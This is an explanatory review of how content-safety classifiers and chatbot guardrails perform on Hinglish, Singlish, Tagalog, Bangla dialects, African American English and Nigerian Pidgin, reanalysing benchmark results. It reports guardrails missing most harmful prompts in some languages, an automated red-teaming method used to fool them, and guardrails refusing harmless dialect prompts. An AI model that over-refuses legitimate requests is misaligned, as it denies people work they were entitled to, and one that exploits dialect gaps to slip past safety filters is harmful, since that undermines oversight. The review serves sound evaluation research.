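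Sabadin and colleagues ran newer models on the same sentences. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. Across all the harmless English sentences that resemble hate speech, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% and PolyGuard 61%. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to check chatbot requests against a broad safety policy, so testing them on hate speech in posts may exaggerate their errors. But speakers of Singlish or Hinglish face the same confusion with words that the models handle less well.

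### Three tools on Hinglish posts

One common response is to combine several classifiers in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, tested this idea at India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). They used three tools:

- Detoxify, an English model that gives six scores, including ones for insults and threats.
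- An "Indic" model that other researchers had trained on abusive language from India, including code-mixed text.
- A rule list that looks for violent threats, references to sexual violence, attacks aimed at a person or group, and extreme slurs.

Chebolu and colleagues then looked at four groups of posts from two Hinglish datasets. The table's first three columns show the share of abusive posts each tool flagged, and the last shows the share of harmless posts it flagged.

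| Tool | English profanity (6,527 posts) | Romanized slurs (3,239 posts) | Violent threats (419 posts) | Benign slang or quoted abuse (199 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| Indic model | 48.8% | 12.6% | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Rule list | 5.6% | 54.4% | 100.0% | 5.5% |

Detoxify caught nearly all the abuse that contained English swearing but very little that relied on romanized slurs. More surprisingly, the Indic model caught only one in eight posts with romanized slurs. The rule list caught over half, with few false alarms.

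The false alarm figures come from a small sample. Detoxify flagged about 125 of the 199 harmless posts, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. These posts are also the most confusing harmless ones, so the tool's false alarm rate on ordinary Hinglish is probably much lower. Over both datasets, 92% of the posts that Detoxify flagged were abusive.

A more serious doubt concerns how Chebolu and colleagues formed the groups. They state that they didn't use the rule list to decide which posts were abusive, but they don't explain how they decided which posts contained a violent threat. The rule list includes violent-threat expressions, and it caught every abusive post in that group. People spell Hinglish in so many ways that a fixed list would be unlikely to catch every post unless the researchers had used the same list, or a very similar one, to select them. If so, the 100% result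 doesn't show how many real threats the list would catch.

One post that the paper lists under violent threats has a rule score of zero, though it apparently tells someone to die because the population has grown too large anyway. The post may come from a third dataset that the table doesn't cover. If it doesn't, it contradicts the 100% figure.

The English profanity group could have a similar problem if Chebolu and colleagues selected it with a list of English swear words, the words Detoxify detects best. Detoxify's 6.7% on romanized slurs is more believable, because an English model is unlikely to recognize Hindi insults. Even that figure may be too low if the group excludes posts that also contain English swearing.

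### A gate for each tool

Because the three tools have such different strengths, Chebolu and colleagues built ToxGate, which is meant to learn when to trust each one. A language model first turns the post into an embedding, *h*. For each tool *s*, ToxGate then takes the tool's score or scores, *t*, and computes:

u_s = ReLU(LN(W_s t_s + b_s))

g_s = σ(V_s [h; u_s] + c_s)

The first line turns the tool's scores into a list of numbers, *u*, of the same length as the embedding. LN rescales these numbers and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. The second line computes the gate, *g*, from the post and the tool's scores together. The function σ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1. W, V, b and c are weights that ToxGate learns from labelled posts. It then adds the gated signals to the embedding:

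h_fused = h + g_Detoxify ⊙ u_Detoxify + g_Indic ⊙ u_Indic + g_rules ⊙ u_rules

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the gate multiplies the matching entry of the signal. A gate value near 0 removes nearly all of the tool's contribution, and a value near 1 keeps nearly all of it. A final layer uses the result to classify the post. In principle, ToxGate could learn to give Detoxify's output a high weight when a post contains English swearing and almost none when the post is in romanized Hindi.

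Over three datasets and four language models, ToxGate raised the mean F1 (averaged over the abusive and harmless classes) slightly, from 0.9094 without the tools to 0.9134. Appending the tools' scores to the embedding gave 0.9104. A simpler ToxGate with a single number as the gate for each tool reached 0.9131, which is nearly all of the improvement.

The gains were larger on explicit slurs, where F1 rose from 0.680 to 0.739, and when the researchers trained on one Hinglish dataset and tested on another. On romanized Hindi, where an English tool is least reliable, ToxGate scored 0.768, slightly below the plain model's 0.770.

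The gates show little sign of having learned when to rely on each tool. Chebolu and colleagues give the average gate values for four posts, including one with English profanity and one with a romanized slur, and all twelve values lie between 0.46 and 0.50. An average could hide variation among a gate's many entries, but Chebolu and colleagues also warn against treating the gates as explanations. They also tested the system by shuffling each tool's scores among the posts. Shuffling Detoxify's scores lowered F1 by 0.027, while shuffling the Indic model's or the rule list's made no measurable difference. The trained system seems to have relied almost entirely on Detoxify, the English tool.

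One of the four posts quotes abuse. The writer tells someone that their sister called herself a *kamini*, an insult for a woman. Of the three tools, the Indic model gave the post 0.27 and the other two gave it 0.00. ToxGate gave it 0.52, which is a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.5.

### Who bears the false alarms

The best-known evidence that false alarms are more common for some dialects than others concerns African American English. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

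The human labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in. A 2022 follow-up study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Researchers have since found the bias in other parts of AI development. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which the filters that clean LLM training data removed a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were also on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect. If a filter removes harmless speech because it looks toxic, later models have fewer examples from which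 to learn that it is harmless.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether current filters still have this problem. They had an LLM rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts from standard English into five other varieties of English, including Singlish, and ran several filters on all the versions. The table shows the results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, and OpenAI's moderation service.

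| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T scored a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. To rule out unusual spelling as the cause, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until their embeddings had changed as much as those of the dialect versions. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate.

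OpenAI's service had hardly any false alarms in any variety, but it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in most of the dialects. A filter can therefore serve dialect speakers worse even if it seldom blocks them by mistake. The prompts are an LLM's imitation of each dialect, and no native speakers checked them, so the figures may differ for real users.

The same experiment suggests that a lack of dialect in the training data may cause the false alarms. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter on standard English alone, its false alarm rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. Real speech would probably require more examples, since the same LLM wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing in this experiment.

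*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) reports a large gap between regional dialects and standard Bangla. Its guardrail estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, safe, or sensitive but acceptable, and blocks the prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. It also sends a prompt to "review" if no label has a probability above 0.55, and in the experiments the chatbot never answered these prompts either. A harmless prompt can therefore go unanswered because its words are unfamiliar to the guardrail.

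With the guardrail, three chatbots refused 73.3% of the harmless dialect prompts, compared with 33.3% to 40.0% of those in standard Bangla. Without it, all three answered every harmless dialect prompt. A fourth chatbot, TigerLLM, refused 60.7% of the harmless dialect prompts and 33.3% of the standard Bangla ones with the guardrail.

The samples are very small. The 73.3% is 11 refusals out of 15 prompts, and the three identical results count as one measurement because the guardrail screens each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. TigerLLM's figures are somewhat better evidence, at 17 of 28 dialect prompts and 10 of 30 standard ones.

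The dialect and standard prompts also differed in content. Hassan and Hossain took the dialect prompts from a collection of regional hate speech and harmless comments, while most of the standard prompts came from tests of chatbot safety. Some of the gap may therefore be due to topic rather than dialect. To separate the two, native speakers would have to write the same harmless requests in both varieties.

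A low false alarm rate can be misleading too. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless look-alikes in romanized Hindi, fewer than in any other language. But it also missed 77% of the hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing, compared with 9% in English. The model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one 84% of the time in English and 54% of the time in romanized Hindi, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Native speakers judged 92% of the romanized Hindi sentences correctly, averaged over the hateful and harmless ones.

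## Failure rates on Singlish and Taglish

Much of the evidence on how often general guardrails fail on a mixed vernacular comes from Singapore, where GovTech, the government's technology agency, builds classifiers and test sets. There is far less evidence on Taglish, though it probably has many more speakers than Singlish.

### Thirteen guardrails on RabakBench

GovTech's main test set, RabakBench, contains 1,341 Singlish texts from three sources, each of which supplied at least 293 (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Some are comments from Singaporean forums. Others are statements and chatbot requests that an LLM wrote from templates, using such comments as examples. The rest come from automated red-teaming, in which one LLM wrote Singlish texts meant to fool a guardrail and another judged whether the guardrail had made a mistake.

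The three LLMs that labelled the texts classed 76.6% as unsafe. Another LLM translated every text into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364 items. Each translation kept the label of its original.

The 2026 version of the paper covers thirteen guardrails. On Singlish, their F1 scores (on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1) ranged from 37.8 for Perspective to 81.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that reads and applies a written safety policy. The smallest version of PolyGuard scored 67.5. The table gives the F1 scores of nine guardrails in all four languages.

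| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 53.9 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 66.0 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 6.9 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.4 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
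| DuoGuard | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

WildGuard scored 78.9 on Singlish, the second-highest result of the thirteen classifiers. Its average across RabakBench's four languages was only 47.3, compared with 86.1 on a group of English tests, but most of that fall comes from Tamil and Malay. AWS scored near zero in Chinese and Tamil, as expected, because its documentation lists only English, French and Spanish as supported languages.

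Small differences between the guardrails mean little. Chua and colleagues give very narrow margins of error, such as 66.42 to 66.58 for AWS on Singlish, but with 1,341 texts the usual 95% margin would be roughly 2 or 3 points in each direction. Azure, AWS and OpenAI are therefore effectively tied.

### How much harm the guardrails missed

Because more than three quarters of the texts are unsafe, a guardrail can score well on RabakBench by flagging nearly everything. A program that flagged every text would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.766:

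F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 ÷ (0.766 + 1) ≈ 0.87

A program that blocks every message would have an F1 score of 87 on the table's scale, higher than any of the thirteen guardrails. Chua and colleagues don't report this figure, which is calculated from their share of unsafe texts. It shows that F1 on this test set penalizes misses much more than false alarms. It doesn't show that the guardrails are worse than useless, since blocking every message has no practical value.

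The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe texts each guardrail missed. If a guardrail flagged texts at random, 76.6% of its flags would be correct. If a real guardrail's precision lies between that figure and 100%, its F1 score gives a range for its miss rate. On this calculation, Perspective missed 75% to 77% of the unsafe Singlish texts in RabakBench, OpenAI's moderation service 42% to 51%, WildGuard 19% to 35% and gpt-oss-safeguard 12% to 31%.

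These texts are harder to classify than ordinary Singlish, however, because some were chosen for having got past a guardrail. The red-teaming mainly targeted the original LionGuard, but also OpenAI's service, AWS, Azure and Llama Guard 3. The LLM that wrote the texts was also instructed to make the safe ones borderline. The results probably exaggerate how often those five guardrails fail in normal use. They also make comparisons unfair, since the test set includes texts chosen for getting past OpenAI's service but none chosen for getting past WildGuard. The red-teaming can't explain all of the low scores, because the two worst performers in the table, Perspective and DuoGuard, weren't targets.

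Differences between harm taxonomies account for some of the other misses. RabakBench counts insults as unsafe, but Llama Guard has no category for them. Chua and colleagues used its "defamation" category as the nearest equivalent. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 1.3 on insults, against 51.7 for OpenAI's service. On self-harm, which both taxonomies cover, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.6 and OpenAI's service 64.8. Llama Guard 3 evidently recognizes some kinds of harm in Singlish fairly well, but it is unsuitable for a company that wants to block insults.

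gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest, but Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own taxonomy as its policy, while the other guardrails applied their makers' definitions. Its lead may therefore owe as much to having the benchmark's definitions as to understanding Singlish. The result is still useful to developers, because writing a local policy for such a model takes much less work than training a new classifier.

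RabakBench can't show how much of the failure is due to Singlish itself, since it has no version in standard English. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) also object in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that texts from online forums mostly reflect how people talk to each other, not how they talk to a chatbot. The template-based requests reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Six guardrails on four Singapore tests

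Results from other Singapore test sets vary too much for any single number to serve as the failure rate on Singlish. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares six general guardrails on RabakBench and three more collections. SGHateCheck is a Singaporean counterpart to HateCheck, the set of short hateful and harmless sentences, and SGToxicGuard is another public test of toxic content. The third is the researchers' own set of 6,249 forum comments and 7,058 chatbot queries that an LLM wrote from such comments. The table gives F1 scores, using only the Singlish portion of tests that cover several languages.

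| Guardrail | Researchers' own test set | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | 69.6 | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8 | 66.0 | 76.8 | 69.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 36.8 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 94.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.5 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |

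Llama Guard 3 ranked second to last on RabakBench, the researchers' own test set, and first on SGToxicGuard. All six guardrails scored 8 to 31 points higher on SGHateCheck than on RabakBench. One likely reason is that nearly every guardrail's taxonomy includes hate speech, while GovTech's labels also cover insults and swearing. The share of unsafe texts probably also differs between the tests, which alone can change F1 substantially.

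Local training doesn't guarantee a good result on these tests. An updated version of the first LionGuard scored 45.5 on the Singlish part of SGHateCheck, lower than all six general guardrails. However, its successor, LionGuard 2, came first on all four tests.

Tan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on careless typing. They made five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench and added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. The F1 of OpenAI's service fell steeply, from 64.0 to 52.2, though random errors differ from people's habitual spellings.

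The first LionGuard's F1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2 when the text had more typing errors. The errors probably made it flag more texts, which raises F1 on a test set where most texts are unsafe, without making it better at interpreting Singlish.

### When harmful messages are rare

Most messages on a real forum or chatbot are harmless, so a guardrail's precision is much lower there than on a test set with many unsafe texts. On Foo and Khoo's Singlish test data, with a threshold of 0.5, the first LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81. OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.56.

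To apply these results to other traffic, one needs the share of harmless texts that each classifier flags. It follows from the precision, the recall and the share of unsafe texts in the test set, *p*:

false alarm rate = recall × p × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − p))

Foo and Khoo's whole dataset is 6.15% unsafe. If the same is true of their test set, the published figures imply a false alarm rate of 3.1% for LionGuard and 1.3% for OpenAI's service. The next table uses these rates to calculate results for a hypothetical 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful.

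| In 100,000 messages | LionGuard 1 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 810 | 560 |
| Harmful messages missed | 190 | 440 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 3,090 | about 1,280 |
| Precision | 21% | 30% |

With either classifier, most flags would be wrong. LionGuard would catch 250 more harmful messages than OpenAI's service, but would also raise about 1,800 more false alarms, or seven for each extra harmful message caught. That could be worthwhile if a flag only sends a message to a human moderator, but probably isn't if the flag makes a government chatbot refuse to answer.

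The share of harmful text in the test data can reverse the ranking. At the share in Foo and Khoo's data, LionGuard has the higher F1, at 0.71 against 0.64, but at 1% harm, OpenAI's service leads by 0.39 to 0.33. An operator could raise LionGuard's threshold to reduce false alarms, and its higher PR-AUC suggests that it would then compare better with OpenAI's service.

The 1% is an assumption, but real traffic may well contain less harm than Foo and Khoo's dataset. They took half of their texts from discussions that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, because unsafe comments were rare elsewhere. Their test data may also contain more harm than the 6% assumed here. They trained the classifier only on texts whose labels all three LLMs agreed on, and about 8% of those are unsafe. If they restricted the test data in the same way, precision at 1% harm would be 16% for LionGuard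 and 24% for OpenAI's service.

### What the Tagalog scores show

*SEA-SafeguardBench* makes a comparison that RabakBench can't, because it pairs prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages with English versions. The languages are Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The benchmark has three parts:

- A general part with 600 prompts and responses from existing English safety tests. Google's translation system produced a first version in each language, and native speakers edited it to sound natural.
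- A cultural part for which native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts about the same local subject, such as a festival or a public figure.
- Another cultural part with requests for content about things that people in a given country should not do.

Tasawong and colleagues tested how well specialized guardrails and general LLMs could tell harmful prompts from safe ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, average PR-AUC was lower in the regional languages than in English by 5.7 points on the general part, 6.1 on the local subjects and 5.4 on the forbidden behaviour. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

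The type of content seemed to matter far more than the language. Between the two cultural parts, average PR-AUC fell by 36.4 points in English and 36.2 in the regional languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the guardrails' weak grasp of local norms. Their examples include two English prompts about Myanmar. Llama Guard 3 flagged a proposed newsletter about touching Buddhist monks without permission, which the local annotators considered harmless. It passed a question about how to violate alms-giving traditions, which the annotators considered obviously harmful.

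However, a smaller share of harmful prompts probably explains much of the 36-point fall. Half of the prompts about local subjects are harmful, compared with about 22% of those about forbidden behaviour, because Tasawong and colleagues counted "sensitive" prompts as safe. The PR-AUC of random guessing would therefore fall from about 50 to about 22 even if the prompts were equally difficult. This doesn't affect the gap between English and the regional languages, since both versions of a prompt have the same label.

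The gap for Tagalog looks modest in PR-AUC but can be very large at the thresholds people use. The next table covers the general part, which has 349 harmful and 251 safe prompts. Tasawong and colleagues report the false alarm rates, and the miss rates follow from these and the published F1 scores.

| Guardrail | Missed, English | Missed, Tagalog | False alarms, English | False alarms, Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
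| OpenAI moderation | 46% | 78% | 5% | 2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 58% | 84% | 7% | 3% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% | 69% | 16% | 17% |
| PolyGuard (smallest version) | 10% | 58% | 33% | 22% |
| PolyGuard (larger Qwen version) | 7% | 15% | 34% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 21% | 29% | 12% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 33% | 9% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general LLM) | 3% | 2% | 44% | 51% |

OpenAI's service missed almost four in five harmful prompts in Tagalog, although its PR-AUC fell only from 88.0 to 80.1. Its false alarms fell by half. It seems to give Tagalog prompts lower scores overall, so an operator could catch some of the missed prompts by lowering the threshold for Tagalog. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, not the usual 0.5. Chua and colleagues also used 0.5 wherever a guardrail returned a probability,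 so some of the Singlish scores might improve with a lower threshold.

A lower threshold wouldn't help Llama Guard 4, because its main problem in Tagalog is false alarms, which nearly tripled. Gemma missed almost no harmful prompts in either language but flagged about half of the safe ones.

These Tagalog scores don't measure performance on Taglish. The prompts are edited translations, and the annotators were not instructed to mix in English as people do in chats. Guardrails might do better on Taglish than on Tagalog, since ten of the eleven that Kumar and colleagues tested did better on artificially mixed prompts than on fully translated ones. But real Taglish also contains slang, abbreviations and English verbs with Tagalog prefixes, which could cancel out the advantage. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on a newer guardrail for the region, tests prompts in the same eight languages and has no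 separate category for Taglish or Singlish.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) reports the accuracy of nine fine-tuned models on short Tagalog sentences similar to those in HateCheck. All nine recognized at least 96% of the hateful sentences with profanity and were just as accurate on dehumanizing statements. On hateful sentences with slurs, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The models did worst on harmless profanity, averaging 44% accuracy, and one got every such sentence wrong. Each model's accuracy on these harmless sentences was a multiple of 25%, so there may have been as few as four of them. The result is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the false alarms on swearing in Singlish and Hinglish.

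### Taglish from an election campaign

Real Taglish text with harm labels exists. *Improving Large-scale Language Models and Resources for Filipino* (2021) describes a dataset of 10,000 tweets from the 2016 Philippine presidential election, each labelled "hate" or "non-hate". Neil Vicente Cabasag and colleagues first published the dataset in 2019, and researchers have since used it to train and test language models for Filipino.

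Montalan and colleagues used the same tweets for the toxicity task in *BATAYAN*. They translated most of the benchmark's other tasks from English but left the tweets unchanged to preserve their natural mix of languages. They gave the task to eight LLMs, which had to choose between two labels. This tests whether general LLMs can recognize abuse in Taglish, but it provides little evidence about the moderation services and guardrails that developers put around a chatbot.

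The selection also made the data tidier than a real feed. Montalan and colleagues balanced the two classes and kept only texts of 20 to 2,000 characters. They excluded any text that was more than half ungrammatical, and reviewers also checked that texts were complete and fluent. When too few texts passed, the team corrected some of the rejected ones. These rules suit a general language benchmark, but they may remove the fragments and improvised spellings that cause a harm classifier the most trouble.

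A researcher could still do a direct test with little effort by running the guardrails from the Tagalog table on the full collection of 10,000 tweets and reporting misses and false alarms separately. To find out whether the mixing itself causes errors, the researcher would also need Filipino speakers to write English and Tagalog versions of a sample. Even then, the results would mostly show how the guardrails handle political abuse from 2016. They would not cover requests people make to chatbots, or slang Filipinos have adopted since.

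## Evidence from Nigerian Pidgin and other creoles

Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole with tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and the rest of West Africa. *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021) describes it as especially well supplied with data for a creole. Nigerian tweets with harm labels appear in *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), *EkoHate* (Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) and *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 African languages.

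| | NaijaHate | AfriHate, Pidgin part | EkoHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled tweets | 35,976 | 10,599 | 3,398 |
| Source | Users located in Nigeria, 2007–2023 | Mainly keyword searches, 2012–2023 | Accounts of three candidates for governor of Lagos, 2023 |
| Language | Mostly English, about 7% Pidgin | Pidgin | 63% English, 26% mixed, 7% Pidgin, 4% Yoruba |
| Annotators per tweet | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

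An agreement score of 1 means the annotators always chose the same label, and 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance. Each team used a different formula, so only large differences between scores matter. EkoHate's low score may partly reflect its extra category, "contempt", for tweets that express strong dislike in a neutral tone. EkoHate's two annotators met to settle their disagreements.

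The collections also overlap, because Muhammad and colleagues relabelled some tweets from NaijaHate. They had found few hateful Pidgin tweets at first, so they added these, asked the public for more keywords and had native speakers pick out likely abuse. About 60% of their Pidgin tweets are hateful or abusive.

### Why enriched test sets flatter a classifier

A test set is enriched when its builders deliberately add harmful posts. They do this because a random sample of 10,000 Nigerian tweets would contain only about 16 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues measured how enrichment affects test scores by building both an enriched set and a random one.

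They first labelled 1,607 tweets, selected using 89 keywords related to hate and 45 for groups it often targets. They trained a classifier on these tweets, ran it over 100 million tweets, labelled 100 of the high-scoring ones and retrained it. They repeated this process 25 times. To test the finished classifiers, they labelled 1,965 tweets that at least one classifier had scored highly and 29,999 tweets drawn at random. The table gives the PR-AUC for hateful tweets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

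| Classifier | High-scoring tweets (50% hateful) | Random tweets (0.16% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| BERTweet, pretrained on English tweets | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T, trained on US hate speech | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Random guessing | about 50 | about 0.2 |

Tonneau and colleagues trained the first two classifiers on their own labelled tweets, and both also scored above 83 on a held-out part of that data. A researcher who had only the enriched sets would have concluded that the classifiers worked well.

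Most of the fall is due to hate being rare in the random tweets. On those tweets, NaijaXLM-T could find 60% of the hate by flagging the 1% of tweets it scored highest. That is about 300 flags, of which 29 would be hateful and 271 would be false alarms, a precision of about 10%. The false alarms are 0.9% of the harmless tweets. If the classifier had the same recall and false alarm rate on 2,000 tweets, half of them hateful, it would flag 600 hateful tweets and 9 harmless ones. Its precision would be over 98%, and its PR-AUC would also rise, although it would be no better at recognizing hate.

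Enrichment also changes which hateful posts are in the test set. More than nine in ten hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained a chosen keyword, against about 3 of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample. A classifier that uses keyword samples is therefore trained and tested on a far larger share of obvious cases than it would encounter in use.

The harmless posts differ too. The random sample had ten offensive tweets for every hateful one, whereas the high-scoring sample had fewer than one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones. Insults that target no group share much of their vocabulary with hate speech, so they often get high scores. But the harmless tweets in the high-scoring sample had already fooled a classifier, so they were harder than average to classify. The scores suggest that the rarity of hateful tweets in the random sample outweighs this effect.

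A low score on random tweets can still be much better than guessing. A PR-AUC of 34 there is about 200 times what guessing would achieve, while Perspective's 60 on the enriched set is only slightly better than guessing.

A second random sample gave similar results. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 20,000 tweets that users in Nigeria posted on one day in September 2022. The best open-source classifier's score fell from 65.7 on existing Nigerian test sets to 30.9 on these tweets, and Perspective's fell from 44.1 to 8.6. The HateDay team notes that its annotation rules drew on those used for the open-source classifier, which may have given that classifier an advantage over Perspective.

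### How many posts people would have to read

No classifier threshold gave both precision and recall above 0.5 on the randomly sampled NaijaHate tweets. Tonneau and colleagues therefore reject automatic removal and estimate how much work it would take for people to check every flagged tweet. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. Moderators would have to read 9,200 a day to find 60% of the hateful ones, which would take about 26 hours at ten seconds each. To find 76%, they would have to read ten times as many.

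These recall figures are based on 49 hateful tweets, so the 60% has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. In HateDay, reading the top 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hate in most of the languages and countries.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful to someone who needs only the clearest cases. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) used NaijaXLM-T to select Twitter users for an experiment. Each user had posted, shared or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. A manual check of 50 selected users found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. Selecting only the clearest cases misses other hateful users, which researchers can accept but a moderation service usually can't.

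### How much of this is about Pidgin

Very little of the NaijaHate result concerns Pidgin. If hate is equally common in every language, only about four of the 49 hateful tweets are in Pidgin or mix it with English. Most of the tweets are in English, which may also explain why BERTweet did as well as the Nigerian model.

AfriHate provides a better measure, with 1,593 Pidgin test tweets that a classifier must sort into hateful, abusive and neutral. The best overall model, trained on all 15 languages, had an average F1 of 78.2 across the collection. It scored only 69.2 on Pidgin, even though Pidgin had the second-largest training set, after Swahili.

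In a single run with a per-class breakdown, the same model scored much lower on hateful Pidgin tweets (49.1) than on average over the three classes (63.7). GPT-4o, given 20 labelled examples, scored 56.7 on the hateful tweets. The examples did not improve its average over the classes in Pidgin, which was 65.9 without them and 65.4 with them, although its average over all the languages rose by nine points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

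Some of the tweets are only loosely Pidgin. One published example of Pidgin abuse is "do you have your Biafra? Senseless fool", in which every word is standard English except the name of the breakaway region. As with Singlish, it is hard to draw a line between the creole and English. Harmful posts also make up a much larger share of the test set than of ordinary Pidgin posts, so precision on ordinary posts would be lower.

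EkoHate has the highest score of the three, an F1 of 95.1 for telling normal tweets from offensive ones. But Ilevbare and colleagues left the contempt tweets out of that task, which removed 18% of the test set and probably many of the hardest cases. With all four labels, the same model's F1 fell to 70.3 overall and to 51.1 for hateful tweets, which it often classed as abusive.

In the two-label task, the model scored about as well on mixed tweets (95.4) as on English ones (94.7). In the four-label task, it scored somewhat worse on mixed tweets (64.2) than on English ones (68.9). Its two-label score of 82.3 on Pidgin is unreliable because it comes from only 25 tweets.

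Classifiers trained elsewhere did worse on the Lagos tweets. One trained on tweets about the 2020 US election scored 77.8 on its own test set and 58.6 on EkoHate. A classifier trained on EkoHate dropped further, from 91.9 on its own test set to 62.7 on the US tweets. Ilevbare and colleagues conclude that their data generalizes better than the US data because 62.7 is higher than 58.6, but the two scores come from different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show which data generalizes better.

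### Familiar words with other meanings

An English-based creole takes most of its vocabulary from English, so an English classifier will recognize many of the words without necessarily understanding the sentence. *JamPatoisNLI* (2022) illustrates this with several Jamaican versions of "I'm eating the food that they gave me." The version furthest from English is:

*Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi.*

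A classifier that doesn't know *nyam* ("eat") or *bickle* ("food") at least receives unfamiliar tokens. An intermediate version replaces these two words with "eat" and "food" and looks much more like English. But *a* still marks ongoing action, whereas in English it is an article, and *dem* is the subject "they".

Nigerian Pidgin can also mislead a classifier that reads it as English. NaijaHate includes the harmless tweet "She don already made up her mind sha", which means that she has already decided. *Don* marks a completed action, but a classifier that read it as a misspelled "don't" would reverse the meaning. EkoHate's annotators labelled "Just dey play oooo" as contempt. *Dey* marks an ongoing action, and the phrase means roughly "keep fooling yourself", although its English words are harmless.

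The opposite error occurs with other Nigerian languages. A Hausa greeting that means "how are you" contains the same letters as an American antisemitic slur, and Tonneau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on US data gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores. Meanings can also vary within Nigeria, where *aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south.

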